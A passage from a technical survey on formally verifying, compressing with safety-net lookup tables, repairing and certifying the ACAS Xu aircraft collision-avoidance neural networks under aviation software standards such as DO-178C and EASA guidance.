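It also narrows the range of each value as it goes. If a unit computes max(0, x − 3) and x lies between 0 and 1, the unit is always off, so the "on" case can be ignored. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest.

They checked ten properties. Three of them show the range of results ("clear of conflict" is the output that advises no turn):

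| Situation | Required output | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | Cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 proofs |
| Intruder 1,500–1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching | Anything except "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 hours |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested | 11.1 hours |

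The counterexample to the last property was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining. In another case, the property was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The team later judged these violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

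Even if a network satisfies all ten properties, it may disagree with the table, because the properties cover only what somebody thought to write down. The head-on property covers about one forty-millionth of a network's input range. Even within that range, a network could advise a left turn where the table advises a right turn and still satisfy the property. To prove agreement, engineers would have to check each cell of the table separately, as the safety nets described by Christensen and colleagues do.

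### Collisions in the closed loop

The head-on property also guarantees very little about safety. It covers only aircraft approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at a distance of 1,800 feet they are less than a second from meeting. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways, far short of the 500 feet it needs to avoid a near mid-air collision. An aircraft can therefore collide even if its network satisfies the property, because whether it escapes depends on the advice the network gave during the previous half-minute.

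Open-loop verification checks one output for one set of inputs. Closed-loop verification follows the whole cycle, in which the aircraft turns in response to an advisory, the turn changes the next inputs, and those inputs determine the next advisory. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted closed-loop verification for the full range of speeds and angles the networks were trained on. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

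One study first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one instead of analyzing their layers. The study then worked backwards from collisions, dividing all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It kept only the positions from which the networks would have issued the command that led to the collision, and repeated the step. If a chain of these steps reaches back to a point where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, the system can fail. If every chain ends before that point, the rounded system is safe.

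The search usually found a failure within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the failures on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder approaching from behind, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

Random simulation would probably have missed the more surprising cases. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters at equal height. Even in 150 million encounters, the slowest intruder in any collision flew at 928 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

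In a proof that took 32 minutes, Bak and Tran showed that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision when using the original networks. The proof doesn't cover those networks even within that range, but designers could build the rounding into the product. Bak and Tran note that the rounded system behaves like a large lookup table, which might make it easier to certify.

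### Table, network or combination

The title of Bak and Tran's paper attributes the collisions to compression, but they analysed the networks, not the table. Replaying each collision with the table in control would show where the fault came from. If the aircraft still collide, a more faithful copy of the table would keep the fault, and engineers would have to change the cost model or the range of the system. If the aircraft avoid the collision, the compression introduced the fault.

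The collisions probably don't all have the same cause. In one, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, and still gets hit. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would mean changing the specification. But the limited range may not be the whole explanation. Starting 60,760 feet apart, the edge of the range, an aircraft flying at its slowest permitted speed, 100 feet per second, would meet a head-on intruder flying at the highest, 1,200 feet per second, in about 45 seconds. The aircraft can cover roughly 4,500 feet in that time, which should be enough to get 500 feet out of the way, so some of the later advice was probably bad too.

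Another collision looks more like an error introduced by compressing the table into a network. A few seconds before impact, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft and the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Directly behind is both −180 and +180 degrees, which are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and training doesn't force the network to treat them alike. Bak and Tran call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

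A third possibility is that the problem comes from how the networks work in combination. The controller switches to a different network whenever the advisory changes. Because each network was trained separately, two of them could each be close to the table and still disagree about when to turn back. There is no diagnosis for the collision in which the intruder comes from behind.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned closed-loop verification of ACAS Xu into a set of test cases for other researchers. They varied all speeds and headings, kept both aircraft at the same height, and found 8 collisions per million simulations when the intruder flew straight and between 411 and 599 when it turned steadily. They thought that verifying the full system was beyond the tools of the time. Earlier closed-loop proofs covered simpler networks. One for HCAS,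 an open-source horizontal system, fixed both aircraft's speeds and took 227 hours of processor time. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute on a machine with 128 processors.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Reluplex's running times are now out of date. Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. Katz and colleagues' ten properties now make up a standard set of 186 questions, each with a limit of 116 seconds.

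In 2026 three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all 186. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47, and most answers took less than five seconds. They also settled whether the network never commands a strong turn when vertical separation is large, a property on which Reluplex had run out of time. The best tools calculate upper and lower limits for all the units in a layer at once, usually on graphics processors, and pass these limits to the next layer. They split the problem into cases only when the limits are too loose to give an answer.

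The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for this classifier, but they cover only limited changes to the pixels of particular images, while some of the ACAS Xu properties cover nearly the whole input range. Factors other than size also make networks hard to verify. On a set of image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify, the best tool answered only 38 of 60 questions.

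A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues penalised three tools for wrong or unsupported answers on the ACAS Xu questions. One of them, an early prototype, gave 46 such answers. Vibecheck, whose developers describe it as "vibe-coded" (written largely by prompting an AI system), came second overall and had no penalties. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and the organisers hope eventually to require a separately checkable proof of such claims. This would be the neural-network equivalent of the checked translations Leroy describes for compilers.

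Properties can also change as people copy them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property, which is more informative than a single counterexample. It describes property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the *best* advisory, whereas Katz and colleagues' property 2 forbids it as the *worst*. Both groups' results could therefore be correct but apply to different requirements.

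One set of questions in the 2026 competition tests closed-loop safety by combining the controller and the motion of the system into a single network. The tools then try to prove that a system starting in a safe region can never leave it. Three tools answered all twelve questions, but the control tasks were small, with two to six state variables. The standard ACAS Xu questions still concern one output at a time. The competition's new question format can also describe properties that involve several networks, so engineers could use it to check whether a retrained network ever gives different advice from the one it replaces.

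## Storing a network's errors in a table, and rebuilding after a change

The ACAS Xu network disagreed with its table at about 2% of the grid points. Because the table is finite, engineers can find every one of these disagreements and store the correct advisory for each. The stored advisories form a safety net, which works as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole table.
2. Run the network on every entry in the table and compare its advisory with the table's.
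3. Wherever the two differ, copy the table's advisory into the safety net.
4. In flight, look for the current state in the safety net first. If it is there, use the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

The combined system matches the table at every entry, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a bigger safety net. Engineers also don't need to hold back test data, because the network only has to memorise a finite list and doesn't have to handle inputs it has never seen.

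### Proof over whole boxes

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. Aircraft are nearly always between grid points, so Damour and colleagues divided the state space into boxes with table entries at the corners. They then used verification programs to check whether every advisory the network gives inside a box is one the table gives at one of that box's corners. If the corners say "weak left" and "strong left", the network may give either of these anywhere in the box, but not a right turn. They added the boxes that failed the check to the safety net.

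DeepPoly, a fast program that calculates limits on the network's outputs, settled many of the boxes. Reluplex and a similar tool, Planet, handled the boxes where those limits were too loose. To keep the work manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft that had already lost their vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes, defined by distance and two angles. The proof doesn't cover other speeds, and some of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved much slower aircraft.

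The two best network designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. According to Christensen and colleagues, the networks took up about 122 and 218 megabytes, while their safety nets took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. The safety nets are small partly because they cover few speeds. The networks' reported size is harder to explain, because the weights of 45 networks with six layers of 50 units need only about 2.4 megabytes.

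### Safety nets for HCAS and VCAS

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and its vertical counterpart, VCAS, and published the code. Both are simplified, open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. HCAS has one network for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories, and each network covers a grid of 32 distances and two sets of 41 angles. VCAS has one network for each of nine previous advisories, and each covers a much larger grid.

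| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety nets | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

(A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.)

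Christensen and colleagues trained each network five times and kept the best one. They trained the networks to predict only the best advisory, not the score of every advisory. In small networks, this reduced the typical number of errors at least tenfold. But ACAS Xu needs the scores in flight, so these networks couldn't simply replace the ones Julian and colleagues trained.

In the design study, the typical VCAS network made far fewer errors than the typical HCAS network. The final average is still worse for VCAS, so a few bad networks probably account for most of its safety net. Christensen and colleagues attribute many of the HCAS errors to the jump between −180° and +180°, which Bak and Tran also suspected, and suggest removing it by giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle rather than the angle itself.

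### Between the grid points

Christensen and colleagues compared the network with the table at individual points, so unlike Damour and colleagues, they proved nothing about the states between those points. Instead, their system rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point and uses the advisory for that point, so it behaves exactly like a table read at the nearest entry.

The original ACAS X instead interpolates between scores, so the two can give different advice between grid points even if they agree at every grid point. The bearings in the HCAS grid are 9° apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 40,000 feet, a 4.5° shift moves the intruder about 3,100 feet sideways. This does no harm where neighbouring points have the same advisory, but it could matter where the advice changes from left to right.

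Without the rounding, the guarantee would cover almost no real encounter, because a network can be right at every corner of a box and still be wrong inside it. Rounding also leaves a finite number of inputs, which made Bak and Tran's exhaustive backward search possible. Such a grid guarantee could therefore be combined with a closed-loop proof, although Christensen and colleagues did not attempt one.

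### How much memory a safety net saves

Christensen and colleagues report that their systems are smaller than a table-based ACAS X by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But their 4 GiB baseline is the memory needed for a much larger system. A fairer baseline, which they do not calculate, is a list of the best advisory at each point of the same grid. Each advisory fits in one byte, and the list needs no coordinates because an advisory's position identifies its grid point.

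HCAS: 40 × 53,792 = 2,151,680 bytes, or about 2 MiB

VCAS: 9 × 4,053,465 = 36,481,185 bytes, or about 35 MiB

Both lists are correct at every grid point without any training, and at this scale they take less memory than the safety-net systems as built.

Better encoding could change that for VCAS. Its safety net uses about 280 bytes per entry, but Christensen and colleagues point out that 17 would be enough, and estimate that the whole system would then take up about 20 MiB. That is smaller than the 35 MiB list with one byte per advisory, but nine possible advisories fit into half a byte, which would shrink the list to about 17 MiB. Christensen and colleagues also suggest replacing the coordinates with grid indices. An index and an advisory fit into four bytes, so the roughly 810,000 errors would take up about 3 MiB, and the whole system less than 5 MiB. For HCAS, no encoding of the safety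 net would make the system smaller than the one-byte list, because the networks alone are larger than that list.

The case for safety nets is stronger for full-scale systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the complete ACAS Xa would have about 130 million states, compared with 4 million for one VCAS network, and that ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. With the same number of networks as before, plain lists would need about 1.1 GiB for Xa and 45 GiB for Xu, too much for a flight computer with 512 megabytes. If the error rates stayed the same and each error took five bytes, the safety nets would need about 130 megabytes for Xa and 840 megabytes for Xu. Xa might therefore fit, but Xu would need more accurate networks or further compression.

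Nobody has measured the error rates at that scale, and they could well be higher. Christensen and colleagues warn that a production version would be considerably larger than theirs, and they present their results as a demonstration of the method. The correctness guarantee would hold even if the safety net were larger than the table it replaced.

### Following one change through

Suppose simulations show that a system alerts too late, and the engineers lower the cost of an alert from 0.015 to 0.008, where a collision costs 1. With one decision left, the table should advise an alert whenever it reduces the risk of collision by more than the alert costs. Four invented states show what can happen:

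| State | Risk removed by an alert | Old table | Old network | New table | New network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | alert | alert | alert | silent |
| B | 0.010 | silent | silent | alert | alert |
| C | 0.004 | silent | alert | silent | silent |
| D | 0.040 | alert | alert | alert | alert |

The edit changes the table only in state B, but the retrained network differs from the old one in A, B and C. The old safety net contained one correction, "silent" in state C. A new comparison shows that the network is now right in C but wrong in A, so the new safety net contains "alert" in state A. When each network uses its own safety net, the old and new systems differ only in B, as the engineers intended. Installing the new network with the old safety net would leave the system silent in state A, where it should alert.

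In a real table, the recursion carries a changed cost back through the earlier seconds of an encounter, so one edit can change the advice in thousands of states. Engineers can list all these changes before training by comparing the old and new tables. If they then rebuild the safety net, and the system rounds its inputs to the grid, the list also covers every change in the combined system's behaviour. Without a safety net, the list covers only the changes they meant to make.

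Recomputing the table can take only minutes, as it did for the 2011 vertical logic. Comparing the VCAS networks with their table should also be quick. Christensen and colleagues measured 46 microseconds per advisory on an ordinary processor, so 36.5 million points would take about half an hour. Training takes the longest. It took eleven days for VCAS on one workstation, although the nine networks could be trained on separate machines.

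The engineers could also keep the old network without retraining it, compare it with the new table and add the changed states to the safety net. If the edit changed the advice at 0.1% of VCAS grid points, this would add at most about 36,000 entries, or 0.6 MiB at 17 bytes each. The safety net would grow with every edit, so they would eventually want to retrain, but a small correction wouldn't have to wait for that.

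Much of the safety evidence has to be redone either way:

| Evidence | After a change in the alert cost |
|---|---|
| Proofs of where each advisory is safe | Still valid, because they don't depend on the costs |
| Comparison of the table with those safe regions | Repeat |
| Simulated encounters, including the rate of unnecessary alerts | Repeat |
| Comparison of the network with the table | Repeat, and rebuild the safety net |
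| Properties proved for the network alone | Repeat only after retraining |
| Comparison of the onboard copy with the trained network | Repeat only after retraining |
| Closed-loop analysis | Repeat |
| Tests of the code that rounds inputs and searches the safety net | Still valid if the code and its capacity limits are unchanged |

The simulations can be large. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes a comparison between TCAS and ACAS Xa as modified by change proposal 1 (CP1), using simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

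### Why retraining changes other advice

Because all the states share the same weights, correcting state B also shifts the scores in A, C and D, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied advisories. Training also usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so each run ends at a different one of the many sets of weights that fit the table about equally well. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models can frequently disagree even when they learn from the same dataset.

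Engineers who train on a complete table can at least calculate an upper bound on how often the old and new networks disagree. If the old network is wrong at a fraction e₁ of the points where the table stayed the same, and the new one at a fraction e₂, the two can differ at no more than a fraction e₁ + e₂ of those points. For two VCAS sets that are each wrong at 2.23% of all points, the bound is 4.46%, or about 1.6 million points. The real number could be much lower, because both may make the same mistakes, but engineers can't tell whether they do from accuracy alone.

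Researchers call such changes prediction churn. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured it on nine chemistry datasets by retraining classifiers on random resamples of the same data. Two retrained classifiers differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8% of the molecules. A network trained on a full table should show less churn, since its examples are not a random sample.

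Averaging five networks trained on different resamples reduced the churn by 40 to 54% but took five times the computation. Averaging five networks trained on the same resample from different random starts didn't reliably reduce it, probably because the churn came mainly from the data. This doesn't rule out a benefit for networks that copy a fixed table. Prastalo and Jablonka also mention training the new model partly to imitate the one already in use. For a controller, this could preserve old errors along with the correct advice. It would also work against the change the engineers wanted, unless they excluded the states where the table had changed from the imitation.

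Engineers can also fix the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the hardware, so that repeating a training run produces the same network. This lets an auditor rebuild a certified network and confirm where it came from. But retraining after an edit can still change advice that the edit left alone, because the first batch containing a changed entry pushes the weights in a different direction.

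### Comparing networks and reusing old proofs

A safety net removes the effects of churn at the grid points, but engineers who want to run the network on unrounded measurements need a proof that the old and new networks agree over whole regions. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this requirement. In the first, the outputs must differ by less than some ε. In the second, both networks must choose the same class, which here means the same advisory. The first problem was already known to be coNP-complete, and the paper proves that the second is too, so any known method may take exponentially long in the worst case.

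VeryDiff follows the two networks layer by layer and bounds the difference between them. This made proofs of nearly equal outputs more than ten times faster in most comparisons, but it didn't help prove that both networks chose the same class. Proofs of nearly equal outputs can still be useful for advisories. If every score changes by less than ε, the best advisory stays the same wherever it led the second-best by at least 2ε. That leaves the states where the top two advisories are nearly tied, which are also the states where churn is most likely.

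Other researchers try to reuse parts of an old proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lists several methods that work when the network changes. IVAN starts with the case splits that worked for the previous network, and FANC transfers limits on the values inside that network. The paper's own method applies when the network stays the same and the question changes, so it wouldn't help after retraining.

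The savings are uncertain even for a fixed network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied "templates", which are ranges of values at a middle layer from which the rest of the proof is known to succeed. If a new question leads to values inside a template, the verifier can stop there. If a template halfway through the network covers half the questions, the verifier saves at most a quarter of the work, and making and searching the templates uses up part of that. Das and colleagues found that the share of questions covered varied widely and that templates sometimes slowed verification. Their own method, which drops templates when they are unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier one.

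For controllers as small as the ACAS Xu networks, starting again after a change is practical. Ladner and colleagues set the time limits for the 186 standard questions so that all of them together take at most six hours. Training takes much longer, so faster proofs would hardly shorten the cycle.

### Repairing a network without retraining

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear formula in each. If only a few regions are wrong, engineers can try to correct those and leave the rest alone. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) does this by adding a small patch network, which applies a correction inside the faulty region and fades quickly to zero outside it.

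In one of Fu and Li's examples, the output must lie between 0 and 2. In the faulty region, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives 2.6 when both inputs are 0.9. The patch subtracts half of x₁ and half of x₂, lowering that output to 1.7 and the largest value in the region from 3 to 2. Fu and Li proved that their method can always find such a patch, and that the patch never makes a correct neighbouring region incorrect if it fades steeply enough.

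They tested the method on one of the HCAS networks. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn whenever an intruder was near and approaching from the left, but it failed in 87 regions. The patches corrected all 87 in about 2.5 seconds, and accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. The method from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), which changes the weights of one layer, also corrected every region but reduced accuracy to 85.6%. In tests with fewer repairs, it broke up to 8% of the correct regions in a mirror-image situation, while Fu and Li's patches broke none. The patches add an average of 66 parameters per region, so 87 patches add about 5,700 to a network of roughly 3,000.

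These repairs concern single outputs, but *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) extends repair to the closed loop. Its method, ReachECO, calculates all the states the system could reach and stops when some of them are unsafe. It then searches backwards, one step at a time, for the latest point when a different action would still have kept the system safe.

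ReachECO works on controllers that divide the states into cells and assign one action to each, so it can change the action in one cell without affecting the others. The verifier then resumes from the earliest step that the change affects. Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers for three simulated control tasks this way. A safety net with rounded inputs also assigns one action to each cell, so it should be possible to repair it similarly by changing single entries.

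Engineers can sometimes repair the proof too. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with barrier certificates, functions that prove a system can never get from its starting states to an unsafe one. When a new obstacle appeared in one test, repairing the certificate near it took 67.9 seconds, while retraining the whole certificate took 1,516 seconds. For a second obstacle, the repair took 13.5 seconds and full retraining failed to finish within two hours. The repair region must be large enough, however. In two other tests, repair failed when the region was 0.6 times its default size.

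Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes that a patch must be small enough for the rest of the safety case to remain valid, and measures its size by the number of weights it changes. Finding such a patch appears to be harder than checking a network, because one has to find new weights and also prove that they work for every input. But the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much of the safety case remains valid. Fu and Li point out that changing a single weight can affect outputs everywhere, whereas their patches add dozens of parameters and leave distant outputs unchanged.

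A local repair can also make a network contradict its specification. Before patching the HCAS network, an engineer would need to check whether the table advises a strong right turn in those 87 regions. If it does, the patch corrects a translation error, although retraining the network may bring the error back. If the table advises something else, the patch makes the network disagree with it. The next comparison would then count the patched states as errors, and the safety net would restore the old advice. To make the correction last, the engineer would have to change the cost model or the table.

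## Airborne software rules and how they treat learned components

A manufacturer that edits a controller's source and rebuilds the controller must still convince an aviation authority that the new version is safe. For aircraft software, the evidence normally follows DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Developers using this standard have an accepted way to trust code generated automatically from a model, but it does not apply to training.

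### The chain from requirement to code

A safety assessment gives each item of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how much evidence the developers need, including how much of the code their tests must exercise (structural coverage).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | As for B, and each condition must be shown to change its decision on its own |
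| B | Hazardous | As for C, and every decision must come out both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage of the code |
| E | None | No requirements |

At level A, Zietsman explains, developers need links in both directions across system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. They also link the requirements to tests. If the greenhouse heater flew on an aircraft, one chain might look like this:

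| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The seedlings survive frosty nights |
| High-level requirement | The software switches the heater on if the reading at dusk is 2 °C or below, or if the thermometer has failed |
| Low-level requirement | Read input 4 and divide by 10. If the result is at most 2, or the fault flag is 1, set output 1 to 1. Otherwise set it to 0 |
| Source code | A few lines that do this |
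| Tests | 5 °C, thermometer working: off. 1 °C, thermometer working: on. 5 °C, thermometer failed: on |

These three tests satisfy even the level A coverage rule, because the second and third each differ from the first in one condition, and that change alone switches the heater on. Developers write such tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

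### Qualified code generators

Many developers express the low-level requirements as a formal model, with blocks for operations such as addition and comparison, and use a program to turn the model into C code. Normally they would have to test that code against the model. Under DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools, they can verify the model instead of the code if they show that the generator is reliable enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) explains that the required level of qualification depends on the tool's potential impact and on the level of the software it supports. A code generator needs strong evidence because it can put an error into the aircraft, whereas a testing tool can only fail to find one.

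Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, used Scade, a qualified code generator. They skipped the low-level tests of the generated code and the usual analysis of how data and control pass through it. They still inspected the model and tested the compiled program against its high-level requirements on the processors meant for the aircraft.

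Aviation has a precedent for trusting recompilation, in which engineers change the model, check it and generate the code again. Zietsman summarises the conditions. The tool's qualification carries over if the tool and its operating environment stay the same. If only the environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the applicant has to analyse the impact and requalify the affected parts. Editing the model changes neither, so engineers can do it as often as they like without revisiting the qualification.

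Qualifying a training program the way code generators are qualified would achieve much less. A correct code generator produces code with the same meaning as its input model, but a correct training program adjusts weights to reduce an average error. It can do this perfectly and still produce a network that gives the wrong advisory in 2% of states, as happened with ACAS Xu. Tan writes that "repeatability is not validation", so fixing the random numbers to make every run give the same network doesn't help either.

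According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to qualify the training environment if they claim credit for it, but prefers them to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also states as a general principle that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. The same reasoning suits a network trained on a complete table, because engineers can compare the network with the table at every entry. They would then probably have to qualify the comparison program, since a fault in it could hide a wrong advisory.

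### Where a network breaks the chain

The traceability chain breaks at the weights because they have no low-level requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing a new standard for machine learning, lists this among the gaps in current certification.

Cofer noted that coverage doesn't help either. The code that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and it executes the same lines for every input. If a heater network had learned to switch off at midnight because of an accident in its training data, the ordinary tests would already have run every line involved, so coverage would show no unused code.

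These gaps matter less for minor functions. At level D, developers don't have to measure code coverage or verify low-level requirements, so a network can come close to satisfying the existing rules. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that selected applications, including a network that classifies runway signs, were compatible with conventional processes up to level C.

Zietsman argues that aviation's principles work for the documents that govern an AI system, such as the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, even if they may not work for the system itself. Each document should link its claims to evidence, state when it stops being valid and define how people will verify it. Expiry conditions are useful for controllers too. Regularly checking a list of the assumptions behind the ACAS Xu table, such as how good the sensors are, could catch model errors that a comparison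 with the table misses.

The rest of the argument is weaker. DO-178C requires developers to connect the requirements document to code and tests. Zietsman concedes that a complete document cannot constrain what an AI system does when it runs, so the proposal keeps the document without that connection. The measurements don't add much support. Zietsman had language models score 34 documents with a scheme Zietsman designed, and acknowledges that this is circular. The share of documents that failed rose from 37% to 94% after Zietsman added two principles, one of which no document satisfied, and raised the pass mark to match. Engineers with a controller computed from a cost model don't need to rely on the document alone, because they can compare the controller with what the document implies.

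### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and Daedalean, a company that makes autonomous flight software, extended this to a W in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. The first V produces a trained model and the second puts it on the aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

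1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the system.
2. They collect, label and prepare separate datasets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the measures of performance, the candidate architectures and the training set-up.
4. They train and compare models until they have a best one.
5. They evaluate that model on the test data and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
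6. They implement it on the aircraft's hardware and software.
7. They verify the implemented version, including its speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. They check independently that they used the data correctly and that it covers the requirements.

Traceability in this process mostly concerns data. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the records should let engineers follow each model version from the raw data through the training runs to the deployed model. After an incident, engineers can use these records to look for the examples that may have caused it. The records show how a weight was produced but do not connect it to a requirement.

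The draft standard from EUROCAE and SAE, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has the same W shape, with a document called the machine learning model description between the two Vs. The description defines every operation in the network and the order in which data passes through them. It leaves out anything that matters only in training, such as the learning rate. The implementers can then treat it as a complete specification, even though its weights come from training.

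Implementation must preserve the meaning of this description. In their 2025 paper on the subject, Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of precision:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, with ideal numbers |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a value is too large for it |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and how to approximate functions such as exponentials |
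| SL3 | The hardware operations and rounding, so that both versions give identical outputs |

The order matters because computers round. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000 because rounding removes each 4, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Developers who stop at a lower level save work but have to allow for larger differences. The method described earlier for adding errors also works for average errors.

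### A helicopter weight estimator

Helicopters have no onboard sensor for their own weight, so operators estimate it by adding up cautious figures for the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. Valot and colleagues describe a network, trained on data from Airbus's in-service fleet, that instead estimates the weight during takeoff from 14 flight measurements, taken twice a second over about twelve seconds. They assume that a safety assessment would assign the network level C. They write the requirements it had lacked, then take it through the second V.

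| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum takeoff weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error at the unfavourable end of a 99% confidence interval | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Explained variation at the unfavourable end of the same interval | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

They calculated the confidence intervals from 10,000 random resamples of the errors on their test data. A separate calculation indicated that they needed at least 1,811 test samples, and they had 2,110.

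These requirements are testable and have reported results, but their link to the network is statistical. No requirement states the correct helicopter weight for a given set of measurements, and Valot and colleagues explain that none could, because there is no obvious formula connecting the two. For a helicopter with a maximum takeoff weight of 5,000 kg, an average error of 1.9% is 95 kg, and a few estimates could be much further off without breaching the limits. The confidence intervals also hold only if future takeoffs resemble those in the test data.

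The second V looks much more like conventional development. Valot and colleagues turned the network's operations into a Scade model, checked the model against the description and generated the code. They required the onboard version to give exactly the same outputs as the trained one, although the error limit would have allowed a difference of 1.1% of maximum takeoff weight. On the test data, eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format met this requirement, including all four that used CompCert, the formally verified compiler that Leroy describes. The ninth failed because the processor multiplied and added in a single step, rounding once instead of twice. Stricter compiler settings removed the difference.

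One team stored the network's weights in a separate data file, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item, so that retraining replaces the file without changing the code or most of the evidence for it. The team had to show that the code is robust for any weights within stated limits. After each retraining, engineers must check that the new weights are within those limits, verify the file's checksum, and repeat the tests of accuracy and numerical stability, because those test results depend on the weights.

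Engineers can trace the algorithm in the traditional way, from a requirement through the model to the code. They can trace the weights to a file and a training run, but only test results connect the weights to the requirement that the estimate be accurate.

The two Vs are not fully separate. The original network used functions that were slow to compute and could produce unlimited values, so Valot and colleagues replaced them with functions that cut off at 0 and 1. This changes what the network computes, and they note that it may need further training to meet its accuracy requirement, which would return the implementers to the first V.

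### Safety nets and EASA's objectives

Unlike the weight estimator, a collision-avoidance network copied from a table has a correct answer for each of a finite list of inputs. Christensen and colleagues use this to argue that a safety net, which stores the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong, meets several objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning. They highlight three of these objectives and match them to their successors in Proposed Issue 03.

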